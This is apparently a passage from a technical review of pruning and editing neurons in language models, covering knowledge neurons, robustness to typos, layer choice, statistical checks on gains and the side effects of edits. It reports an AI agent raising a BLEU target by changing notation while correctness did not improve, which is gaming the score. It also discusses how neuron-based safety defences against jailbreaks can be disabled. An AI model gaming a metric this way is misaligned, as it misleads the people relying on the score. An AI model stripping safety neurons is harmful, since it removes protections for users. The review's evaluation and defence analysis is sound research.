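With the method, the answer mostly survives as long as one group remains, then drops sharply once none does. The 2025 version shows the same pattern in both models, but the method's lead over the best rival on the summary measure of the final jump was much smaller on LLaMA2-7B (11.6 against 10.5) than on GPT-2 (26.8 against 8.7).

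This result follows partly from how the groups were chosen. The last step keeps only groups that support the answer by themselves, so the answer should survive when one of them remains. In GPT-2, the answer also kept about 44% of its original probability when every group was suppressed, so neurons outside the groups contribute too.

The experiment also doesn't distinguish degeneracy from redundancy, since exact duplicates would satisfy the formula too. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how nervous systems control movement, sets three conditions for establishing degeneracy: finding several solutions that produce the same behaviour, describing how each is organised, and testing them in contexts they weren't selected for. Chen and colleagues met the first condition and attempted the second. Meeting the third would require suppressing each group and checking which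 other facts the model recalls less well. Someone would also need this information before pruning a group that looks redundant.

### Corrupted questions

For the robustness experiments, Chen and colleagues trained both models further on the 2018 facts in their dataset to make sure the models had learned them. They then corrupted each question by replacing one token with a special character, inserting a special character, or deleting a token.

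They suppressed the degenerate neurons, either by zeroing their activations or by zeroing their connection weights, and measured how much less probable the right answer was for the corrupted question *Q*\* than for the intact question *Q*:

$$\Delta = \frac{P(Q)-P(Q^*)}{P(Q)}$$

Corruption made little difference to the probability in the unmodified models, but lowered it by roughly 30% to 50% with the degenerate neurons suppressed. Suppressing the same number of the fact's other knowledge neurons had an effect 0.46 to 1.11 standard deviations smaller, and suppressing random neurons had a much smaller effect.

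The comparison with other knowledge neurons is a good control, but the measure exaggerates the effect. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 80% for the intact question and 70% for the corrupted one, a relative fall of 12.5%. Suppressing all the groups in GPT-2 cuts the probability for the intact question by more than half, to about 36%. If corruption still lowers the probability by ten percentage points, the relative fall is 28%, although the model is no more sensitive to corruption than before. Counting correct answers avoids this problem, and suppression lowered accuracy by only about ten percentage points or less on corrupted questions that the models had been getting right.

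Chen and colleagues also tried the opposite, doubling the activations or connection weights of the degenerate neurons on corrupted questions that the models got wrong. This corrected about twice as many answers as doing the same to the other knowledge neurons, though the models still got most of the questions wrong. The sample was small, as the test statistics in the paper imply about 560 such questions for GPT-2 and 87 for LLaMA2-7B.

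This would be hard to turn into a defence against typing errors. The researchers used the right answer to find each fact's neurons, so doubling those neurons pushes the model towards an answer the experimenter already knows. A deployed system would have to work out which fact a garbled question was about before it could choose which neurons to strengthen. Strengthening them permanently might avoid that step, but it could also make the model give the same answer to questions about something else.

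The 2024 version treats false statements as another kind of altered input. The researchers labelled a statement true if the degenerate neurons for its relation had a high average attribution score. This method had an F1 score of 0.502 on LLaMA2-7B, compared with 0.468 for ordinary knowledge neurons and 0.036 for asking the model directly. Even with neurons found from the true answer, the score was only 0.682. If half the statements were true, calling all of them true would score 0.667, so the method is not a useful fact-checker. The 2025 version leaves the experiment out.

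### Learning new facts

Biologists associate degeneracy with the ability to adapt, and Chen and colleagues looked for the same link in language models. They found the degenerate neurons for facts dated 2018, then trained the models on false answers dated 2019. They invented these answers to ensure that the models hadn't already learned them.

When training could change every weight, it substantially changed about 80% of the degenerate neurons in GPT-2 and 82% in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 61% and 52% of other knowledge neurons and 3% and 0.6% of random neurons. The researchers then trained only one set of neurons at a time.

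| Model | Neurons trained | New facts | New facts, reworded | Old facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Degenerate | 57.8% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-2 | Other knowledge neurons | 54.7% | 31.9% | 50.1% |
| GPT-2 | Random | 13.2% | 7.9% | 40.9% |
| GPT-2 | All | 62.9% | 56.0% | 19.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Degenerate | 68.2% | 59.9% | 62.9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Other knowledge neurons | 64.7% | 51.9% | 60.8% |
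| LLaMA2-7B | Random | 48.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | All | 69.2% | 59.9% | 35.7% |

Training only the degenerate neurons taught the models nearly as many new facts as training everything, and the models forgot far fewer old ones. Chen and colleagues infer that models tend to learn through these neurons. The accuracy figures give a good practical reason to train a small, well-chosen set of neurons. The overlap figures are less surprising, because the new facts had the same subjects and relations as the old ones. The neurons for the old facts would therefore already be active on the new training text, and training tends to change active neurons most.

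### Whether pruning makes a model fragile

Ali and colleagues prune models to make them more robust, whereas Chen and colleagues' results suggest that some of a model's dispensable neurons keep it robust. Both could be right, because Ali and colleagues tested their pruned models only on ordinary benchmark questions.

Suppose a model stores a fact in two groups of neurons, either of which is enough to recall it, and a typing error disables each group independently 20% of the time. The model then fails on the 4% of misspelled questions that disable both groups. Pruning one group raises the failure rate to 20%. Accuracy on correctly spelled questions doesn't change, so a search that uses only those questions can't detect the loss.

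Pruning could also make a model more robust if the deleted neurons were responding to a misleading detail of the input. Sun and colleagues reported gains on reviews altered to expose shortcuts, which offers some support for this idea, although their method gave some neurons new values instead of deleting them.

Nobody appears to have pruned a model's influential neurons to raise its accuracy and then tested the same model on corrupted questions. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) came close in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, where they zeroed neurons in Google's Gemma 2 models and measured accuracy with and without typos. They gave the models a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, "cygnet". They then inserted a stray letter or digit into the most important word of the definition and looked for neurons that became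 more active. Because a typo also makes the tokenizer split a word into more pieces, they subtracted each neuron's activation on correctly spelled text split into the same number of tokens, or on normal text if that was higher. They zeroed the 0.5% of neurons with the highest remaining activation.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Accuracy, no typo | Accuracy, one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 100% | 86% |
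| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 98% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 2B | "Typo neurons" | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 100% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Random | 99% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | "Typo neurons" | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 100% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Random | 98% | 94% |
| Gemma 2 27B | "Typo neurons" | 96% | 91% |

Zeroing the typo neurons lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 16 percentage points on clean definitions and 13 on misspelled ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons help the model process grammar and word forms in general, as well as typos. The clean scores started at 100% and could only fall, because the researchers kept only definitions that each model had answered correctly. This makes it hard to tell whether zeroing the neurons made the models more sensitive to typos in particular.

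The study also offers some independent support for the idea of backups. Typo neurons were common in the early layers of Gemma 2 and in the late layers of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Tsuji and colleagues infer from where the neurons were active that either set can repair a misspelled word from its immediate surroundings when the other is inactive. Suppressing each set separately would test this more directly.

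The clearest case of pruning that preserved ordinary performance but reduced robustness comes from robotics. In *SPAR*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) compressed the language model inside a system that controls a robot arm. One version kept about a tenth of the MLP neurons and 90% of the running vector's width, and was then trained in simulation. It succeeded on 97.8% of standard tasks, compared with 97.7% for the full-size system after the same kind of training. When conditions such as the camera angle or starting position were changed, it succeeded on 78.2% of tasks, compared with 84.5% for the full-size system. The result shows that a standard test can miss a substantial loss of robustness, but it doesn't show what happens when someone deletes a few influential neurons, because Zheng and colleagues pruned for size and retrained the model afterwards.

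Comparisons between unpruned models support the same caution. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models recognise what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models tested by several percentage points.

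### Retraining a few neurons against hostile prompts

Attackers keep changing a prompt until it works. Developers who defend against such prompts by changing neurons usually retrain them instead of pruning them. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* describes SN-Tune, a method that trains only the neurons tied to safe behaviour. According to the paper, SN-Tune lowered a harmfulness score from 65.5 to 2.0 for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and from 93.5 to 3.0 for Vicuna-13B. A second version keeps the safety neurons separate from those the model needs for general tasks, so that later training on an ordinary task is less likely to disturb them.

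*NeST* (2026) describes a similar defence for companies that host a model and let outsiders reach it only through prompts. The defence changes only a small set of neurons, so a company can store the changes and use them to restore safe behaviour in versions of the model it has since trained for other purposes.

Targeted Neuron Tuning, published in *Findings of ACL* in 2026, retrains only the neurons linked to a particular attack and reports safe-response rates above 90%. If the test used the same attack that guided the choice of neurons, a high rate shows only that the model has learned to resist that attack. Showing protection against new attacks requires testing with attacks kept out of both the search for neurons and the retraining, as in the FiNE safety tests, which changed both the harmful question and the trick used to get an answer. Even with a 90% safe-response rate on new attacks,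 an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 65% of the time if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success.

Concentrating safe behaviour in a few neurons also makes it easier to remove, since anyone who can change the weights needs to disable only those neurons. *NeuronGuard* (2026) instead masks 5% of the neurons during training so that the signal for refusing harmful requests spreads to others. The evaluation covers six attacks, including one aimed at the safety neurons themselves, and measures both unsafe answers and accuracy on ordinary tasks. Studies that prune neurons to raise accuracy would also benefit from measuring both.

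## Choosing how much to change and testing the gain

Nobody has a formula that predicts what share of a model's neurons to prune. Experiments suggest rough limits, but their results conflict about which layers are safest to prune, so carefully testing whether the pruned model is better matters more than the rule used to choose the initial share and layers.

### How many neurons a model can lose

Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam looked for the limit in four Qwen2.5 models, two specialised for mathematics and two for programming. They recorded each neuron's average absolute activation on the model's own task and on unrelated reading questions and conversations, and scored the neuron by

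$$S_i=\frac{\mu_{\text{task}}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_{\text{task}}$ and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ are the two averages and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation over all the prompts. They then removed the lowest-scoring neurons, taking the same share from every layer. Finally, they retrained the pruned models briefly with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved, before and after retraining.

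| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 → 93.1 | 82.5 → 82.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 47.6 → 48.8 |
| 15% | 89.2 → 90.3 | 76.5 → 78.7 | 74.4 → 82.9 | 38.4 → 51.2 |
| 20% | 85.7 → 88.3 | 68.9 → 74.4 | 65.9 → 78.1 | 32.9 → 44.5 |
| 25% | 82.9 → 86.1 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 59.8 → 78.1 | 22.0 → 43.3 |
| 35% | 57.9 → 73.8 | 22.4 → 51.3 | 43.3 → 68.3 | 6.7 → 31.1 |

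Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam put the limit for pruning at 15% to 20%, beyond which accuracy fell faster and the models more often got stuck repeating themselves. But the results varied by model. The small programming model lost 15 points after the first cut, while the large mathematics model had its steepest fall between 25% and 30%. A limit of 15% is a sensible warning, but each model should be tested separately.

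Accuracy also didn't reflect some of the damage. With 30% of its neurons pruned, the large mathematics model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but the share of its outputs that ended in endless repetition, often after a correct answer, rose from below 1% to 99.7%.

Choosing neurons by score beat choosing them at random in all four models and at every share of neurons selected, although the comparison used only two random selections. The score is still crude because it compares a neuron's activity on two kinds of text without measuring how useful the neuron is. It can therefore rank a neuron that is highly active on both below one that is barely active on either.

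Retraining after the 35% cut recovered 43% to 59% of the lost accuracy, but it did not restore any model's original accuracy, even after the 5% cut. The researchers report no results for an unpruned model given the same retraining, so some of the recovery may come from the extra training alone.

These limits apply to removing the least relevant neurons from every layer. Removing only 5% of the most task-specific neurons brought the same models close to failure. Ali and colleagues also delete influential neurons, but far fewer and from only one layer.

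### Which layers to prune

Taking the same share from every layer is simple, but it ignores differences between layers. Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ing Through the Drift*, describe a method called DART that switches neurons off while the model runs and gives each layer its own share. It compares the running vector before an MLP layer, *y*, with the vector after it, *z*, and calculates the layer's sensitivity as

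$$S=\bigl(1-\cos(y,z)\bigr)\,\frac{\lVert z-y\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. If *y* is (1, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1), the score is 0.29. If the layer adds (1, 0) instead, the score is zero, even though the vector has doubled in length.

DART removes fewer neurons from sensitive layers. It sets each layer's share in proportion to

$$\left(1-\frac{S_l}{\sum_j S_j}\right)D_l$$

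and then applies upper and lower limits. The factor $D_l$ depends only on depth. It is 0.25 for the first layer, 1 for the middle layers and 0.35 for the last. The measured part varies much less. A layer with 10% of the total sensitivity gets 0.90, and one with 1% gets 0.99. Most of the difference between layers therefore comes from a fixed assumption about depth, not from the measurement.

Tyagi and colleagues tested the assumption by removing 70% of the neurons from one layer of Llama 3.2 3B at a time and measuring accuracy on exam questions in different subjects. Pruning an early layer often lowered accuracy across subjects, while pruning a late layer often left it unchanged or raised it.

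Their explanation is that early layers work out basic features such as word forms and grammar, which every later layer relies on. Late layers contain more neurons tied to particular subjects, so removing the ones that don't fit the question may reduce interference. Pruning often improved results on high-school biology but consistently worsened them on world history, perhaps because the model spreads historical knowledge over more neurons. Some of the improvements could be luck, since the experiment tested many combinations of layer and subject.

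These gains came from removing the neurons least active on the subject, whereas Ali and colleagues reported gains from removing the most influential ones. If opposite choices can both raise accuracy, a gain by itself is weak evidence that the deleted neurons held a harmful shortcut.

A different kind of experiment also suggests that early layers are more sensitive. Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to the running vector after one layer of LLaMA-2-7B and tracked it through the remaining layers. The noise was 1% as long as the vector, about the size of the disturbance that pruning causes. The remaining layers usually amplified noise added after early layers and reduced noise added after middle and late ones. But layers only a few positions apart could behave differently, so depth alone doesn't reliably predict how sensitive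 a layer is.

When the researchers made the noise a hundred times smaller, it grew wherever they added it. This is a reason not to choose layers by gradients alone, because a gradient predicts the effect of a very small change.

Late layers are not always safe to cut either. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that models tolerated the removal of whole layers after the point where the right answer begins to score higher than the others, but their performance collapsed when earlier layers were removed too. In Qwen3-4B, that point came so late that only the last sixth of the model was safe to cut.

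Pruning a different share of each layer may not be worth the effort. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compared three ways of dividing light pruning among layers. For one 7B reasoning model, equal shares worked best and beat the unpruned model. *PALS* (2026) suggests that uneven shares gain little in newer models because their layers matter about equally. However, both studies removed individual weights, and removing whole neurons is a coarser change.

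The sample text used to choose which neurons to prune also matters. Tyagi and colleagues asked a model to write about electric cars and then about Italian food, and switched off half of its neurons based on their activity during the first 100 tokens. The model continued fluently about cars but produced only repeated headings for the food section. Restoring the neurons at token 400 fixed the problem, but restoring them at token 500 was too late. Anyone who prunes permanently should therefore measure neuron activity on text that covers everything the model will have to do.

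### An agent that edited and pruned a mathematics model

In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) checked their gains unusually thoroughly. They gave an AI agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash full access to the weights of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The agent could freely analyse and train on 495 problems, but it could test its changes on another 150 problems only 50 times per run. The researchers hid two more sets, of 248 and 450 problems, from the agent and ran every task three times.

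The first task was to improve the model's BLEU score on second-order differential equations by changing at most 131,072 weights. BLEU here compares the symbols in the model's final formula with those in a reference answer. On the first hidden set, the three edits raised BLEU by 24% to 32% on these equations and roughly doubled it on a simpler type with polynomials.

The edits had not made the model better at mathematics. When Koltcov and colleagues substituted each solution back into its equation, 76% to 83% of the second-order solutions were correct after the edits, compared with 81% before. The reference answers used `C_{1}` for a constant, while the model left out the braces. The two print identically, but BLEU counts them as different. In all three runs, the agent found this difference and changed the model's notation.

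Only the check on correctness showed that the edits did not help a user who wanted better solutions. The other controls showed that the agent's edits achieved something that random edits and a prompt could not. Random edits of the same size in the same layers changed BLEU by less than 0.01, and the model did not follow a prompt asking for the reference notation.

The researchers also multiplied one edit by different strengths and tested the results on the 150 problems.

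| Strength of the edit | BLEU, second-order | BLEU, polynomial | Second-order equations solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.461 | 0.363 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.373 | 86% |
| 0.75 | 0.594 | 0.384 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.589 | 80% |
| 1.25 | 0.578 | 0.938 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.542 | 0.942 | 40% |

A developer who looked only at BLEU might well choose a strength of 1.25 or 1.5, where the polynomial score is highest. At 1.5, the model solves fewer than half as many second-order equations as the original model, but its BLEU on them is still higher.

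### Two masks with almost nothing in common

In the second task, the agent had to prune as many MLP neurons as possible without lowering BLEU by more than 0.01 on any of three equation types. The three runs produced masks (lists of neurons to remove) covering 22%, 15% and 12.5% of the model's 250,880 neurons.

The two smaller masks met the limit on both hidden sets. They contained 37,632 and 31,360 neurons but had only 86 in common, whereas two random selections of the same sizes would share about 4,700. The overlap was so small because most of one mask's neurons were in the last seven layers and nearly all of the other's were in the first six.

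The second mask conflicts with the advice to spare early layers. The agent's own measurements were inconsistent too, since pruning the early layers did the most damage in one run, but pruning the middle layers did more in another. So the neurons in a mask that works aren't the only ones a developer could prune. Removing both sets may not work, though, because the 22% mask already lowered the share of second-order equations solved on the first hidden set from 81% to 68%.

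Ordinary pruning methods that pruned every layer by the same share missed the BLEU limit even at 5%. BLEU again understated the harm. Removing a random 5% of neurons lowered BLEU only from 0.461 to 0.436 on second-order equations, but the share of equations solved fell from 88% to 48%. The comparison favours the agent because only the agent could vary the share between layers.

A third task was to remove whole layers and repair the damage. The three tasks produced eight final versions of the model, and three of them missed the limit on the first hidden set. Those three had passed on the 150 problems by less than one problem, while every version with a larger margin also passed on the hidden set. The three missed by at most 0.005, and one of them passed on the second hidden set. But with 50 problems of each type, a limit of 0.01 amounts to only about half a problem, which is far too little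 to tell whether a change is safe or passed by luck.

The second hidden set was an imperfect test because some of its reference answers used a different notation, and the researchers rewrote them after the first evaluation. For the same model outputs, the 22% mask lost 0.059 on one equation type with the old references and 0.003 with the new ones.

### A real gain, and damage that the score missed

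Koltcov and colleagues repeated the editing and pruning tasks on a different problem, assigning one of seven emotion labels to each Reddit comment. The original model used a listed label in only 39% of its answers. The agent's edits raised the average F1 score from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451 on the first hidden set.

Most of the gain came from choosing the right label more often, rather than from learning to answer with one of the listed words. The agent tested this by building a version that always answered with a valid label but had no help in choosing the right one, and its F1 was 0.101. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.424 when the researchers used it to set the weights that the agent had picked, so an AI agent is not needed to calculate the change once someone knows where to make it.

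Pruning was much less consistent, with the three runs removing 14%, 21% and 55% of the neurons. The 55% mask failed on the second hidden set. The 21% mask passed on both hidden sets, but the score it had to preserve depended only on which of the seven labels had the highest probability, not on what the model wrote. With this mask, the model named a listed emotion in 2% of its answers, down from 39%, so any user would have quickly noticed that it no longer did the task.

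An automatic search without an AI agent, also limited to 50 tests, removed 15.9% of the neurons when it ranked them all in a single list, but could remove no more than 4% when it took an equal share from each layer. At least in this model, how the removals were divided between layers clearly mattered for whole neurons.

### How far random changes can get

The random edits in the mathematics experiment were a weak control because nobody searched through them for a good one. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison in *Self-WSP*. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, propose changes to its own weights, and a program kept the changes that helped on practice questions. They then replaced the model's proposals with random ones, using the same selection rules.

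Random proposals raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 12% to 32.8% at best, and the model's own proposals raised it to 31.9%. On the harder MATH500 problems, random search found no improvement with the same number of attempts, while the model's proposals reached 17.3%. A search can therefore produce a large gain on one test even when its proposals are random. *Neural Thickets* (2026) also describes a method that randomly perturbs trained weights and selects from the results.

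Random changes could help because the original model got stuck repeating itself and failed to finish about 90% of its answers. Almost anything that broke the loop raised accuracy. Someone who sees a large gain after pruning should check which errors have disappeared before concluding that the model reasons better.

Ling and colleagues also measured how much the score varies across repeated runs of the unedited model. They made 352 single random edits and tested each on 128 questions. On GSM8K, 24 of the edited models scored above the 95th percentile of those runs, but about 18 would do so by chance if none of the edits had any effect. At least one edit was useful, as it reached 22.3% on the full test.

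Small practice sets caused the same problem in the main search. In one version, the program kept any change that led to at least one more correct answer on a set of 64 questions, provided accuracy didn't fall on either half of the set. In more than 40% of the rounds where the program kept a change, accuracy fell on separate questions.

### A procedure for checking a gain

The steps below apply to both editing and pruning. They assume that a developer has at least 1,000 labelled examples, or can collect them.

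1. Before starting, choose a second measure that is closer to what users need than the target score. For a mathematics model, this could be whether the solution satisfies the equation. For a classifier, it should include what the model actually writes, because the probabilities of the permitted labels can look healthy when the written answers do not. Count unfinished and repetitive outputs as well.

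2. Divide the examples into three sets. Use one to choose neurons, another to compare shares and layers, and keep the last for a single final test. The second set should have several hundred examples, since ten or even 50 can't distinguish small differences.

3. Before changing any weights, try to get the same result with a prompt that includes a few worked examples.

4. Start with small cuts in one layer at a time, then try larger shares and combinations of layers. Prefer a setting whose neighbours also work. If pruning 10% of a layer helps but 8% and 12% do not, the gain is probably luck. Where the aim is to limit a loss, leave a margin larger than the normal variation in the score.

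5. Repeat the same search with the neurons in several random orders. Compare the chosen neurons with the best result from each order, not just with the original model.

6. Vary the strength of the change and record both measures each time. An edit can be multiplied by 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and so on. For pruning, scale the neurons' activations down in steps before removing them completely. If the target score keeps rising while the second measure falls, the change is exploiting the score.

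7. Repeat the whole process with different examples and report every run. Ling and colleagues also marked some runs for testing before they knew how those runs would turn out. In one setting these gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K, while the best of all the runs gained 49.

8. Use the final test set once, and write down beforehand what will count as success. If the result is disappointing and the developer goes back to adjust the model, the next version needs a new test set.

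The final test should compare the two models question by question. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes such a comparison, fixed in advance, with 490 problems and eight answers to each. *Keel* (2026) describes another with 1,000 new questions and the same random seeds for both models, which removes some of the chance variation.

If the changed model corrects *b* of the original's mistakes and makes *c* new ones on *n* questions, the gain and its approximate standard error are

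$$\text{gain}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose pruning corrects six answers out of 100 and spoils three. The gain is three percentage points, but the standard error is also about three points, so the result could easily be chance. If pruning instead corrects 60 answers out of 1,000 and spoils 30, the gain is still three points but the standard error is only 0.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 30 spoiled answers are worth examining separately, because they may share a topic or question type that the pruned model can no longer handle.

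## Damage to other knowledge and abilities

Changing a neuron is likely to have side effects because each neuron affects the model's output on many inputs. Even a careful test on the target task can't detect these effects. Early editing methods could ruin a model with a single edit. Newer methods can make thousands of edits before serious damage appears, but they reliably protect only inputs like those their designers sampled.

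### Why a change spreads

If an editor changes neuron *i*'s value vector by $\Delta v_i$, the layer's output changes by $a_i\,\Delta v_i$ on every prompt, where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on that prompt. An edit chosen for one prompt therefore also affects any other prompt that activates the neuron. Pruning is the case where $\Delta v_i = -v_i$.

In the miniature model, replacing the Dublin neuron's value vector (2, 0) with (0, 2) makes the model output "Cork" as the capital of Ireland. Suppose the prompt "The Book of Kells is on display in" also activates this neuron, and the rest of the model gives "Dublin" a score 0.5 higher than "Cork". The table shows the probability of "Dublin", which is the right answer to this prompt whichever city is the capital.

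| Neuron's activation on the second prompt | Original model | After the edit | After pruning the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 57% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 89% | 25% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 97% | 8% | 62% |

At an activation of 0.8, for example, "Dublin" leads by 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1 before the edit and trails by 1.1 after it. Any activation above 0.25 changes the edited model's answer for the book to "Cork". Pruning does less harm here because it only removes support for "Dublin", while the edit also adds support for "Cork".

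Later layers can hide some of the damage. Suppose a backup neuron in a later layer activates only when "Dublin" leads by less than 1, and raises the lead to 1. On the question about the capital, "Dublin" normally leads by 2, so the backup is inactive and an attribution search gives it a score of zero. Pruning the Dublin neuron would lower the lead to −1, but the backup raises it to 1, and the model still answers "Dublin" with 73% probability. The deletion looks fairly harmless, but the answer now depends on the backup. Pruning the backup as well lowers the probability to 27%, although pruning the backup alone would have changed nothing.

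Compensation can also happen without a backup. Most transformers rescale the running vector to a standard size before each part uses it. If a deletion shortens the vector by 10%, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains by about 11%. But later layers don't reliably repair damage. In Jing and colleagues' noise experiment, they usually amplified disturbances from early layers.

### Related facts that no longer agree

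An edit can also fail to change other facts that should change with it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these implied changes "ripple effects". In one of its examples, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table gives accuracy over all questions of each kind.

| Kind of question | Example | Right response | ROME's accuracy on GPT-2 XL |
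|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 26.5% |
| Fact about the new answer | What does Prince's sibling do? | Include Carminowe's profession | 37.9% |
| Indirect description of the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Include Carminowe | 37.7% |
| Other fact about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before | 37.6% |

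The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions the model had passed before the edit. The last row therefore means that ROME damaged more than 60% of the other facts GPT-2 XL had known about the subject. The edits did carry over to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", at least 86.8% of the time in every setting tested.

Well-known subjects were harder to edit consistently. On GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more connected facts need to change when a model knows more about a famous person.

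Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better than ROME. For popular subjects, a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model's accuracy on logical consequences was 57.2% with the prompt and 22.0% with ROME. Its accuracy on other facts about the subject was 78.0% with the prompt and 20.6% with ROME. The prompt's failures were also less harmful. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 errors for each method, and LLaMA gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 18% of the prompt's failures and 34.5% of ROME's. In most of the prompt's failures, the model gave a reply such as "unknown".

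An edited fact may also take a different route through the model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany in GPT2-XL, "Germany" became the leading candidate by layer 24, whereas in the original model the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39. This is only one example, but a fact that takes an unusual route may not be available where later reasoning depends on it.

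Edits spread unevenly because they follow shared weights, not logic. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of two answers' log probabilities, a small training step of size η that makes the first answer more likely changes the second's log probability by about

$$\eta\, g_1\cdot g_2$$

The gradients of two facts can be much more or less similar than the logical connection between the facts would suggest. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines whether gradient similarity predicts how well related facts update. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal vectors, which need not match the connections people see between facts.

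### General abilities after one edit or many

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) edited facts in language models and then tested eight unrelated abilities, including mathematics, dialogue and summarising. A single edit with Dai and colleagues' original method, one of those they used, lowered LLaMA-1's performance to nearly zero on every task.

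The same rule raised BERT's perplexity only modestly, so its fixed multiplier may be far too strong for other models. Changing only a few neurons does not guarantee a small effect.

ROME caused damage more gradually. Performance fluctuated and then declined as edits accumulated. Gu and colleagues tracked how far the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix had moved from their original values.

| Number of ROME edits | Weights changed by more than 7.7% | Weights changed by more than 17.1% |
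|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

After 15 edits, more than half of the matrix's weights had changed by over 17.1%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model overfits to the edited facts, which harms its other knowledge and abilities. The measurements support the simpler claim that the changes accumulate, but they don't show which changes cause the harm.

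### Collapse after a few edits

Average scores can hide the rare edits that ruin a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make thousands of separate edits from a standard dataset, restoring the original model after each one. They classed a model as collapsed if its perplexity rose above 1,000. GPT-2 XL collapsed after 77 of the edits, GPT-J after 85 and Llama-2-7B after 21. For each model, that is less than 0.4% of the nearly 22,000 facts in the dataset, too few to affect an average noticeably. The worst edit to Llama-2-7B reduced its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 68% to 0.1%.

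In the two GPT models, the subject of most dangerous edits was a single common word at the start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues reproduced the effect with a new edit that placed China in Antarctica and raised GPT2-XL's perplexity fiftyfold. The cause is ROME's formula, which divides by $c\cdot k^*$. In this case, both that number and the size of the weight change were about a thousand times outside their normal ranges.

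The usual locality score is weak evidence about the whole model because it tests only a few unrelated questions. It can miss a collapse completely. After one edit to GPT-2 XL, about a product called Motion, the locality score was perfect, but the model's perplexity was 6,275 and its accuracy on two-choice questions about everyday physics was 55%, close to guessing. After another edit, the locality score was zero, but accuracy on the same questions was a normal 71%.

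Yang and colleagues then made 107 edits in a row to Llama-2-7B, using either ordinary facts or "hard" ones whose edits had collapsed at least one of the three models.

| Edits | Perplexity | Everyday physics | Open trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 78.5% | 18.6% |
| ROME, ordinary facts | 38 | 78.0% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT, ordinary facts | 100 | 70.7% | 1.2% |
| ROME, hard facts | 119 billion | 54.0% | 0% |
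| MEMIT, hard facts | 68,500 | 52.6% | 0.1% |

The first two rows show why ROME can look safe in a short test. Perplexity, which the researchers recommend as a quick warning sign, detects collapse but can miss severe damage. In the third row, the model had lost nearly all its ability to answer trivia questions at a perplexity of 100, far below the researchers' threshold of 1,000.

### Success rates under realistic testing

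Edits also work less well than most papers report, which makes the damage harder to accept. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, used six methods to teach the chat version of Llama-2-7B the right answers to questions it had answered wrongly. When asked these questions again in the ordinary way, the model got only 38.5% right, compared with about 96% under the tests that earlier studies used.

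Those tests helped the edited model in four ways. They used the same bare prompt for editing and testing. They gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it predicted each next word, which is called teacher forcing. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer and gave credit for partly correct answers.

The table shows what happened on Llama-3-8B as Yang and colleagues removed these advantages one after another.

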